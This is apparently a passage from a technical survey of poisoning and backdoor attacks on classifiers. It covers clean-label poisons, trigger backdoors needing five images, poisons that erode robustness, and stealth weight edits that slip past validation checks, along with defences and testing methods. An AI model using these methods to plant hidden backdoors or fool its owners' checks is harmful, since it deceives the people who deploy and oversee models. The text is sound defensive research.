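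The attack was much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer. They used a small network with 74.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tried to make it call an airplane a frog. A single poison failed because retraining changed the earlier layers, which moved the poison's latent representation back among the frogs while the airplane's stayed where it was. To prevent this, they made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack then worked on 53 percent of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70 percent of the airplanes the network had been least confident about.

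Even in the successful attacks, the last layer's boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. The attacks worked because the target's latent representation moved across that boundary. In the notation of the first section, retraining only the last layer changes F, while full training mainly changed Φ. Both move the boundary in the space of images, because the model now classifies the unaltered airplane differently.

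### A thin band between two classes

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, look for a region where the boundary meets little resistance. For each class they compute a prototype μ, the average latent representation of its examples. The "ambiguous boundary band" between classes 1 and 2 contains every latent representation z for which

|⟨z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, μ₁ − μ₂⟩| ≤ ε.

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which here measures how far z lies from the midpoint along the line joining the prototypes. The band is therefore a flat slab halfway between the two classes, and ε sets its thickness. The formula does not use the model's boundary, so the band follows the boundary only if the boundary also runs roughly halfway between the prototypes.

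The attacker takes k examples from the band and gives them all the label of the target class. Feng and colleagues use an influence function to estimate the resulting change in the weights θ:

Δθ ≈ −(η/N) H⁻¹ Σ∇ℓ.

N is the number of training examples, η is the step size of training, Σ∇ℓ is the sum of the loss gradients of the k relabelled examples, and H is the Hessian on clean data. From this the paper derives the proposition that the share of the band the model still assigns to other classes shrinks exponentially as k grows, and that clean accuracy falls at most in proportion to k/N.

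The proof has three steps.

1. Each relabelled example has a bounded gradient, so k of them can change the weights by at most a constant times k/N.
2. In the band, the target class's score starts at most ε below its rival's. If each relabelled example closes this gap by an average of m, the expected gain is km. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, makes it exponentially unlikely that the gain is less than half of that. Once km/2 exceeds ε, the target class takes over.
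3. An ordinary input changes its answer only if the gap between its top two scores was smaller than the change that the new weights can cause. If one ordinary input in a thousand has so small a gap, clean accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Low density matters at the third step. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme case for a linear classifier. If the clean data does not vary at all in some direction, such as a pixel that is always black, one sufficiently large poisoned example in that direction plants a backdoor and leaves every answer on clean data unchanged. The clean classifier gives this example a score of zero, so it lies exactly on the boundary, but no ordinary example counteracts its effect in that direction. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter for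 unusual training examples would catch it.

### What the proposition assumes

Feng and colleagues' proposition requires a linear final layer, bounded latent representations and gradients, and few clean examples near the boundary. It also requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward in every direction, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It further assumes that the poisons act independently and, on average, push toward the target class. These last two assumptions together come close to assuming the conclusion, since enough independent pushes toward the target class must eventually succeed.

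The proof also changes only the final layer's weights and leaves the latent representations unchanged. This matches the dog-and-fish experiment, but not the network that Shafahi and colleagues fully retrained, where the latent representations moved and the final boundary did not.

It is also doubtful that poisons act independently. If they did, an attacker could rank them one by one and take the best. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the success rate of attacks on a language model ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on which poisons the attacker drew from the same pool, with the number of poisons, the trigger and the clean data held fixed. A method that scored whole sets of poisons beat the best influence-based methods by an average of 30 percentage points. *Diversity Matters* (2026) similarly reports that, for images, poisons spread across different regions of the latent space did better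 than those chosen by six other methods.

The proof also depends little on where the poisons are. Its first and third steps hold for any k examples with bounded gradients, and in the second step ε describes the inputs the attacker wants to capture. The proposition therefore shows that inputs in the band are easy to capture, but not that poisons in the band are the best way to capture them. Feng and colleagues do say that a relabelled example in the band changes the weights about ten times as much as an interior example of equal size. In logistic regression, if both had false labels, the interior example would pull harder, so the difference would have to come from lower resistance.

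### Five poisoned images in 50,000

In practice, Feng and colleagues create ambiguous images with a trigger, a faint pattern φ that they blend into an image x:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αφ.

The attacker uses a public model and a small data set of their own to adjust φ until images from all classes have nearly the same latent representation once they carry the trigger pattern. Because the resulting cluster includes images from every class, it should lie somewhere between the classes, although the supporting proof assumes this balance. The attacker then adds a few images with the trigger to the training data, either with the target label or, in a clean-label version, with their original labels. After training, any image with the trigger falls in the cluster and gets the target label. The attack is therefore a backdoor and requires the attacker to alter inputs when the model is used, which Poison Frogs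 does not.

Feng and colleagues poisoned 0.01 percent of the training data, or five of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The table gives the range of results for three convolutional networks and three transformers, two common designs for image classifiers. The ranges cover attackers who know the owner's model and data and attackers who know neither.

| Data set | Convolutional networks: attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Transformers: attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
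|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3–100% | −1.9 to +0.3 | 88.1–99.9% | −1.1 to +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3–100% | −3.6 to +0.9 | 87.4–100% | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.9–100% | −7.6 to −2.2 | 90.7–100% | −1.5 to −0.1 |

These success rates are high for so few poisoned examples. At the same poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the next best attack, Narcissus, succeeded 39.1 percent of the time. According to Feng and colleagues, Narcissus needs to poison 0.05 percent of the training data to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, and BadNets, an early backdoor attack, needs to poison 7 percent.

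The claim about accuracy is less well supported. The paper's introduction gives a loss of less than 0.5 percentage points, but every convolutional network lost at least 2.2 points on TinyImageNet. Ten poisoned images in 100,000 seem unlikely to cause that much loss alone, so part of it may come from other differences between the training runs. An owner who knew what score to expect would still notice a drop of five points. The attack best fits this report's definition of a boundary shift on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of convolutional networks changed by no more than 0.3 points when the attacker knew what kind of data the networks would be trained on.

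The experiments don't show how much the band itself contributes. Feng and colleagues varied the strength of the trigger and the amount of data used to design it, but did not compare their cluster with an equally tight one outside the band. Five examples might be enough simply because the network represents all images with the trigger similarly.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether the most effective poisons lie near the decision boundary. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) recommends adding the trigger to correctly labelled texts about which a model is nearly undecided. These texts contain little evidence for their label, so the model is more likely to learn to link the label to the trigger. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that effective poisons are not simply the low-confidence examples around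 the boundary. Discarding the examples with the lowest confidence during training removed more clean data than poison and left effective poisons behind.

### Genuine examples that changed almost nothing

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the examples near the boundary are genuine and correctly labelled. A tabular foundation model uses a set of labelled rows, called the context, to predict a new row's label without further training. Someone who controls the context can therefore move the boundary without changing the weights.

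Nassiri and colleagues tested how well two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, tell malicious network traffic from harmless traffic in two data sets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. They measured the distance from each candidate row to the nearest row of the opposite class. They filled up to 20 percent of a 2,000-row context with the closest rows, taking equal numbers from each class, and drew the rest at random. They also trained XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on the same rows.

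Raising the share of these rows from zero to 20 percent lowered average accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, and never by more than the standard deviation across five trials. Accuracy on the tenth of test rows closest to the opposite class did not systematically decline either. But on CIC-IDS2017, ten context rows with a trigger and a false label were enough to create a backdoor with a success rate of 95.9 percent on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 percent on TabICL.

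The result is consistent with that of Feng and colleagues, because the added examples affect the model differently in the two experiments. In the false-label version of the attack by Feng and colleagues, all the poisons push the model toward one class, in a region that contains almost no other examples because of the trigger. The rows of Nassiri and colleagues come equally from both classes, so their effects largely cancel out, and their correct labels help the model learn the right boundary. An example near the boundary can have a lot of influence and still help to keep the boundary in place. Such examples are useful to an attacker when their labels consistently push the boundary one way and few ordinary examples nearby counteract them.

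The experiment also had limits that could have hidden an effect. The models started with over 99 percent accuracy, so the classes were easy to separate. Nassiri and colleagues ranked the rows before putting the features on a common scale, which lets features with large numerical values dominate the distances. The rows they chose may therefore not have been the ones closest to the models' own boundaries. They also measured accuracy without counting changed answers or targeting particular rows, so they could have missed a few changes. They warn against extending the result to other ways of selecting genuine rows.

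### Separating the label from the location

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, separated the effects of label and location by replacing one context row with an exact copy of the target. On 30 data sets, a copy with the wrong label changed an average of 53 percent of TabICL's correct answers and 65 percent of TabPFN's. Three mislabeled copies changed almost all of them. When the copies had the true label, only one answer changed from right to wrong across all the data sets, models and numbers of copies. Performance on other rows hardly changed in either case. The targets whose answers changed after a single mislabeled copy had started closer to the boundary than those whose answers stayed the same.

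False labels far from the boundary can do more damage than those near it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that adding wrong labels near the boundary lowered three models' accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points, while reversing the labels of the most central rows lowered it by 2.8 to 3.7 points. This is consistent with the stronger pull of mislabelled examples far from the boundary.

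How far one false example can move the boundary also depends on how flexible the model is. Alparslan trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. A single false copy changed 98.7 percent of the answers from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only 1.8 percent of the answers from logistic regression. The logistic regression had at most 100 features and usually well over a thousand training rows, so it could not fit one false row without getting many others wrong. The last layer in the dog-and-fish experiment was also a linear classifier, but it had more weights than training examples, so it could fit the poison with almost no loss of accuracy on the other examples.

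## Bringing the boundary closer to every input

The attacks described so far move the boundary past particular inputs. An attacker can instead move it closer to most inputs without changing the model's answers on them. This leaves the model open to evasion and to errors from ordinary noise, such as rain on a camera lens.

### Tilting a straight boundary

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements, x₁ and x₂, to separate two classes. The first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. The second averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The natural boundary is x₁ = 0. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, this boundary gives an accuracy of 99.96 percent, and the average member of each class is 1 unit from it.

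An attacker changes the boundary to x₁ + 20x₂ = 0. Because x₂ is almost always within 0.03 of zero, the new term rarely outweighs x₁, and accuracy falls only to 99.72 percent. But the distance from a class average to the boundary is now 1/√(1² + 20²), or about 0.05. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 were added to both measurements, accuracy would be 99.95 percent with the original boundary and 82.6 percent with the tilted one.

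The test set doesn't reveal this because a change of 0.05 in x₂ is five times the standard deviation of x₂. Ordinary examples almost never differ that much in x₂, so they don't show how the model would respond to such a change.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this idea into an attack on trained models. For a linear classifier with weights w, they find a direction u in which natural images don't vary and replace w with w + ku. The new term doesn't change a natural image's score, so the classifier gives the same answer however large k is. The image's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of w + ku, so that distance shrinks toward zero as k grows. They tried values of k from 0 to 100 on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate stayed at 2.0 percent.

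They then attacked the first layer of a four-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN data set). They edited the layer's weights so that tiny changes along the 32 directions in which the training images vary least caused large changes in its output. Accuracy was 92.0 percent before and after. Across 1,000 test images, the median alteration needed to make the network give a chosen wrong answer with 95 percent confidence fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22.

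This edit works poorly on convolutional networks, whose first layers consist of small filters with little room for tilting. Tanay and colleagues attacked these networks by poisoning the training data instead. They built a faint pattern from directions in which the images hardly vary, added it to some CIFAR-10 images, and gave those images a target label. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data made the network highly sensitive to the pattern. This is a backdoor, because the boundary comes close to every image in only one direction, which the attacker knows.

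### Bending the loss around each image

Deferred poisoning also works through the training data, but it needs no particular trigger. In *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can slightly alter every training image but leaves the labels alone. The attacker doesn't know the owner's network or interfere with training. In the main experiments, no pixel value changes by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

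To design the alterations, the attacker trains a network of their own and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the alterations δ fixed and adjust the weights θ to minimise L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), y), the loss on the original images plus the loss on the altered ones.
2. Keep θ fixed and adjust δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), y) − tr(HᵀH).

Here H is the Hessian with respect to the image's pixels, not the weights as in the previous section. The term tr(HᵀH) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of H, so in the second step the attacker looks for alterations that keep the loss low but make its curvature high. After enough rounds, the attacker gives the altered images to the owner, who trains on them as usual.

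High curvature makes a network fragile near images that it fits well. The slope of the loss is close to zero there, so a small change h to the image raises the loss by about ½hᵀHh, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. In the direction of greatest curvature σ, this is ½σ‖h‖². With two classes, the answer changes when the loss reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss starts near zero, the change needed therefore has size about √(1.39/σ), and a hundredfold increase in curvature reduces it by a factor of ten.

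The tilted boundary follows the same rule. In logistic regression, the greatest curvature at a given score is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The tilt raises this sum from 1 to 401 without changing the class averages' scores, and the margin shrinks by a factor of √401, or about 20. But curvature is only a proxy for the margin, since doubling all the weights of a linear classifier changes the curvature without moving the boundary.

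This argument explains why a sharply curved loss is dangerous, but not why a new network trained on the altered images should end up with one. He et al. support the second claim with experiments.

Computing H for a single CIFAR-10 image took them about 8 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card, so they replaced tr(HᵀH) with ‖Hv‖², where v is a vector of length 1. This measures how fast the slope changes along one direction, and takes about 0.008 seconds. It never exceeds tr(HᵀH), and for a randomly chosen v it averages tr(HᵀH) divided by the number of pixel values, so raising it tends to raise tr(HᵀH) too. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024), a longer version of the paper, reports that poisoning all of CIFAR-10 takes about 240 minutes. Using ‖Hv‖² did almost as much damage as using tr(HᵀH).

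### Nine networks, three of them with stable accuracy

He and colleagues measured robustness by the smallest alteration to an image that changes a network's answer. They expressed its size as a percentage of the image's size and averaged this over the validation set. They searched for the alteration with several methods. DeepFool treats the boundary near the image as flat, steps toward it, and repeats. It measures the total change across all pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that raise the loss, and measures the largest change to any one pixel. In the table, the first number in each pair is for clean training data and the second for poisoned data.

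| Data set | Network | Accuracy | DeepFool score | PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 1.19 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 1.24 → 0.39 | 1.01 → 0.57 |
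| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 1.21 → 0.45 | 1.48 → 0.62 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 5.39 → 1.10 | 1.98 → 0.93 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 2.57 → 1.24 | 1.73 → 1.03 |
| SVHN | ResNet50 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 2.48 → 1.16 | 1.59 → 0.97 |

The attacker designed the alterations on VGG16, so the other rows show that they also work on networks the attacker didn't use. But the paper's claim that clean and poisoned accuracies are "almost the same" holds only for TinyImageNet. On the other two data sets, the networks lost between 4 and 14 percentage points of accuracy, which an owner who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. Even on TinyImageNet, the damage depends on the measure, since the DeepFool scores fell by about two thirds but the PGD scores fell by only 12 to 16 percent.

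An attacker can hide better by poisoning fewer images. In the longer version of *Deferred Poisoning*, altering 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images lowered VGG16's accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.87, while its DeepFool score fell from 1.19 to 0.73. At 20 percent, accuracy was 0.88 and the effect on robustness was mixed, with the DeepFool score falling to 1.03 but the PGD score rising slightly. The 40 percent attack still required altering 20,000 images, whereas the backdoor of Feng and colleagues in the previous section needed five.

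Poisoned networks also lost more accuracy than clean ones under random noise. He and colleagues added four kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 test images, including one that imitates photographs taken in dim light. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percentage points in the clean networks and by 23 to 36 in the poisoned ones. With Gaussian noise, the clean VGG16 scored 0.80 and the poisoned one 0.45. These tests used only CIFAR-10, where the attack had already lowered accuracy without noise, so they don't show how noise would affect TinyImageNet networks with unchanged accuracy.

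### Defences and what they cost

On CIFAR-10, poisoning lowered ResNet18's DeepFool score from 1.24 to 0.39. He and colleagues tried to restore it with common changes to the training images, such as masking patches or removing colour. JPEG compression worked best, but raised the score only to 0.60. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights around which the loss is flat, raised it only to 0.41. In the longer version of the paper, they suggest that this method fails because it flattens the loss with respect to the weights, while the attack curves it with respect to the pixels.

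Adversarial training did better. In this method, the training program repeatedly alters images to fool the current network, then trains the network to classify them correctly. The score rose to 0.79, and a variant called TRADES reached 0.85. A defence that directly penalises curvature with respect to the pixels reached 1.54, but accuracy fell to 0.71, compared with 0.76 for the undefended poisoned network and 0.81 for the clean one. On VGG16, however, the same defence raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80. He and colleagues didn't apply these defences to clean data, so it is unclear how much the poison reduced the robustness that each one normally provides.

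Robust training can lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), seven image classifiers lost between 8 and 18 percentage points of clean accuracy when adversarial training replaced standard training. DenseNet-201, for example, fell from 74.8 percent to 64.1 percent.

### Poisoning networks that train for robustness

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) tested poisons that cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the targeted class from 93 percent to almost zero. The same poisons had hardly any effect on networks trained for robustness with added Gaussian noise, so robust training looked like a good defence. Mehra and colleagues then designed poisons to attack the robustness itself.

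Their target was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then no alteration smaller than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 99 percent to 1 guarantees a radius of 0.58, while a vote of 60 to 40 guarantees only 0.06. The answer is the same in both cases. An attacker can therefore shrink the guarantee ninefold without causing an error.

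Mehra and colleagues solved two nested problems to find their poisons. The inner problem is to train a network robustly on the poisoned data, and the outer one is to adjust the images of one class to minimise the average guaranteed radius for that class. For ships in CIFAR-10, the average radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06. An attack on the smoothed classifier confirmed that the boundary had moved closer. The average alteration needed to fool the classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

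This attack would be easy to notice. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on ships fell from 86 to 27 percent, which would show up in per-class accuracy and by itself lower overall accuracy by about six points. A test on handwritten digits came closer to shifting the boundary without lowering test scores. With more smoothing noise, the average radius for the digit 8 fell by half, from 1.48 to 0.73, while accuracy on that digit fell from 99.2 to 90.7 percent. That drop in accuracy would lower overall accuracy by less than one point, though a per-class check would still show it.

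A later attack improved clean accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, introduced the term "stability attack" for poisoning that aims to destroy robustness. They start from the fact that images contain many weak clues to their class, each useful but easy to erase with a small alteration. Suppose a clue has an average value of +η in one class and −η in the other. Adversarial training with a budget of ε trains the network against an opponent who can shift each clue by ε. If ε is larger than η, the opponent can reverse the clue, so the network learns to ignore it.

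The attacker strengthens every clue by ε in the direction of the correct label. This raises each clue's average strength in the poisoned data from η to η + ε, so η remains after the imagined opponent subtracts ε. The network therefore learns to use the clues as it would in ordinary training. When the owner deploys it on unpoisoned images, where the clues average only η, a real opponent can reverse them. Tao and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. They also prove that giving the imagined opponent a budget of 2ε during training is always enough to guarantee robustness to alterations of size ε.

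In their main experiment, they adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training data and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned data, 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned data, 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks. An owner who looked only at clean accuracy would prefer the poisoned network to the clean one. The larger budget restored the robustness but eliminated the extra clean accuracy, and finding the right budget takes repeated training runs.

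This attack also needs control of much of the data. With 80 percent of the images poisoned, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 43.7 percent, compared with 50.6 percent with none poisoned. With 40 percent poisoned, it was 49.2 percent. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), larger alterations lowered robust accuracy further on another data set, CIFAR-100.

### Testing under attack and under noise

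A model's owner can check for all these attacks by measuring accuracy on adversarial and noisy inputs as well as clean ones. This works if the owner picks a suitable size of alteration and knows what result to expect. Tao and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained normally on clean CIFAR-10 data scored 94.2 percent on unaltered images and zero under a PGD attack of size 8/255. Networks trained on poisoned data also scored zero, so testing at that size can't distinguish poisoned networks from clean ones. With PGD alterations of only 1/255, He and colleagues found that a clean VGG16 scored 0.71 and a poisoned one 0.21.

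*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) also stresses the choice of size, and reports minimum accuracies under attack from 3.49 to 90.13 percent for MobileNet alone. A single score therefore means little on its own, but the owner can compare it with the score of a network trained the same way on data from another source. The comparison should preferably cover several runs, since robustness can vary widely with the random seed.

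The computation is manageable for a small classifier. A 20-step attack on 10,000 test images requires 200,000 gradient calculations. Randomised smoothing requires more computation. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used 1,000 noisy copies of each input, which would mean 10 million classifications for the same test set. Using fewer copies gives a more conservative guarantee. With 200 copies, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reported certified accuracy up to 30 points below the robustness it measured under attack, though the two figures also count errors differently.

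Testing with random noise takes less computation because it needs no gradients. It can reveal a network that is fragile in many directions, as the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks were, but it is much less likely to reveal a tilt in a single direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the component of random noise along any one direction is typically only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of the noise's total length. An attack that follows the gradient is much more likely to find that direction.

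Testing a model under attack may also reveal some backdoors. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes a method by Fares and Nandakumar that flags a model as poisoned if it is unusually sensitive to small alterations. Results from He and colleagues give this some support. All five backdoor attacks they tried on VGG16 lowered its DeepFool score, from 1.19 to between 0.64 and 1.01, although they conclude that backdoors don't make a model more vulnerable.

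Measuring curvature directly is less reliable. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied kernel regression, a simplified model of wide neural networks that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. For one common measure of similarity, a cluster of mislabelled examples at distance r from an input that shifts the model's output there by Δ adds r²Δ²/ℓ⁴ to the squared slope, where ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. As r approaches zero, this term vanishes but the shift remains. The squared slope is only one part of the curvature, so the result doesn't rule out every curvature test. But in experiments with deep networks, Granziol also found that backdoors began to work at poisoning rates too low for the curvature to reveal them.

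Tests under attack also have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a dishonest trainer can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. Someone with the secret key can then change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly so that it carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search without the key can find any input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. A robust classifier with this addition would therefore pass every practical test, even though a small change to any input could make its answer wrong.

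Goldwasser and colleagues also give constructions that stay hidden from someone who can inspect all the weights, but these cover only networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that for one of these constructions, anyone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own construction covers a class of deep networks, but its key reveals very different inputs that get almost the same output, so it doesn't bring the boundary closer to ordinary inputs.

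Owners can sometimes disable a hidden backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before classifying it, so that the attacker's precise alteration no longer works. The noise must be somewhat larger than the alteration, so the owner needs to know how large the alteration can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger alteration, and adding enough noise to stop it may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

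## Editing the weights of a trained model

An attacker who can edit a trained model's weights can move its decision boundary without changing the training data. But most weights affect the scores of many inputs. In the spam filter, the edit that blocked the shop's newsletter also blocked some other emails. To stay unnoticed, the attacker needs an edit that changes the score of the chosen input and hardly any others.

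### Early edits that lowered accuracy

In *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2018), Liao, Zhong and colleagues edited a trained spam filter so that chosen spam messages would pass as legitimate. The filter used logistic regression on the words in emails, many of them from the energy company Enron. Their program adjusted the weights step by step toward the wrong answer and penalized large changes. Over 100 trials, getting one message through lowered accuracy by an average of 0.68 percentage points, but getting five through at once lowered it by almost 45. A spam message shares many words with other emails, so changing those words' weights also changes the other emails' scores.

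Editing the weights to target one image lowered the test score of a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) by only 0.35 points, and targeting two images lowered it by 0.39. Liao and colleagues also tried the simplest form of poisoning, adding a target to the training data with the wrong label. With one target, this worked in at most 5 percent of trials, so editing the weights was far more reliable.

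In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) limited the damage by requiring the model's answers on a set of non-target images to stay the same. With one target image and 999 of these others, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent on MNIST and from 79.5 to 78.5 percent on CIFAR-10. With 16 targets and only 34 others, it fell to 29.7 percent on MNIST and 18.3 percent on CIFAR-10. The attack could usually change the answers on only about ten targets, even when given more. It assumes an attacker who changes the weights through memory faults, which the next section covers.

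Even in the best MNIST result, the edited model got a net 80 fewer answers right on a test set of 10,000, a drop that an owner who reused the same test set would notice. The edits were in the network's last layer, where changing a weight alters the scores of many images.

### A neuron that responds to one input

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, avoided this side effect by adding a neuron (one of a network's simple arithmetic units) that outputs zero for almost every input. They introduced the term "stealth attack" for such an edit. The model's owner tries to detect it by checking whether the model's outputs on a secret validation set have changed.

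The 2021 paper by Tyukin and colleagues gives the fuller definition. As in the first section, Φ turns an input into its latent representation and F turns that into a score. The attacker replaces F with an altered version F_a. The attack succeeds, for chosen numbers ε ≥ 0 and Δ > 0, if

|F(Φ(u)) − F_a(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every input u in the validation set, and

|F(Φ(u′)) − F_a(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ for the trigger u′.

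The attacker knows an upper limit M on the size of the validation set, but not its contents. The definition only requires the score to stay almost the same on the validation set and to change a lot on the trigger. It doesn't mention correct answers, so the attacker has to make Δ large enough to change the predicted class.

A single added neuron can do this:

F_a(x) = F(x) + D · ReLU(⟨x, w⟩ − b).

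Here x is a latent representation, w and b are the neuron's weights and threshold, and D scales its output. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The attacker connects the neuron to the score of the class the trigger should produce.

To picture how it works, suppose that the latent representations of all validation examples lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and let x′ be the trigger's latent representation. The attacker sets

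w = κx′ and b = κ‖x′‖²(1 + γ)/2,

where κ controls the strength of the response and γ is a little less than 1. The neuron then switches on at a flat plane that cuts across the line from the origin to x′. With γ = 0.9, the plane crosses that line 95 percent of the way to x′. For every point on the origin's side of the plane, the neuron outputs exactly zero and the score stays the same, so ε can be zero. The trigger lies just beyond the plane, where a large enough κ produces any change the attacker wants.

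The attack fails if a validation example also lies beyond the plane, which is unlikely in high dimensions. To leave some room for error, Tyukin and colleagues count a trigger x′ as spoiled by a validation example v if ⟨v, x′⟩ ≥ γ‖x′‖². The triggers that v spoils fill a smaller ball, whose radius is at most 1/(2γ), or about half that of the full ball when γ is close to 1. In two dimensions, a disc of half the radius covers a quarter of the area. In n dimensions the share is about 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 20 is about one in a million. Even 10,000 validation examples can therefore spoil only about 1 percent of the possible triggers.

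An attacker who picks x′ at random from the ball thus succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ. As γ approaches 1, this approaches the simpler bound

1 − M · 2⁻ⁿ,

which is 99.05 percent for M = 10,000 and n = 20. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee is 92.2 percent. A larger γ requires a stronger neuron, because κ must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the neuron's weights by about ten, which may make them easier to spot.

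The guarantee holds whatever the validation set contains, because only the attacker's choice of trigger is random. Collecting more validation examples is a poor defence in high dimensions, since each extra dimension doubles the number needed. In low dimensions, the bound doesn't help the attacker. For example, when n = 10 and M = 10,000, M · 2⁻ⁿ is almost 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### What the later theorems change and assume

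The 2020 theorem treats the trigger as a point in the latent space, but a real attacker needs an input that the network maps to that point. In the 2021 paper, Tyukin and colleagues include this step. The attacker picks a random point at a distance δR from the origin, where R is the radius of a ball that contains the validation examples and δ is at most 1. The attacker then searches for an input whose latent representation lies close to that point. The remaining error, as a share of the distance δR, is at most α. If the search is perfect (α = 0), the probability of success is at least

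1 − M · c · (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ),

where c depends only on n and is about 0.09 for n = 20. As γδ approaches 1, this bound approaches certainty in any dimension, which the earlier one did not. The reason is that hardly any of the ball lies beyond a trigger at its edge. With M = 10,000, n = 20 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 99.99 percent for a trigger at the edge (δ = 1), but it guarantees nothing for a trigger halfway out (δ = 0.5).

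The theorem assumes that the attacker knows a suitable R, that every point on the sphere has an input that maps close enough to it, and that the search always finds that input. In many networks, some points on the sphere have no such input. For example, a ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so no input maps close to points with large negative coordinates. Tyukin and colleagues suggest using only the directions in the latent space that small changes to a chosen image can reach. This makes the assumption more realistic but lowers n, which weakens the guarantee.

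Their second theorem gives the same guarantee for triggers that start from a chosen image, which helps the attacker disguise the trigger as an ordinary input. The third covers attackers who can change only some features of the latent representation, and it holds even with a much less precise search. The table compares the guarantees for 2,500 validation examples in 200 dimensions, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3.

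| Search error α | First and second theorems | Third theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | No guarantee | 88.6% |
| 20% | No guarantee | 14.8% |

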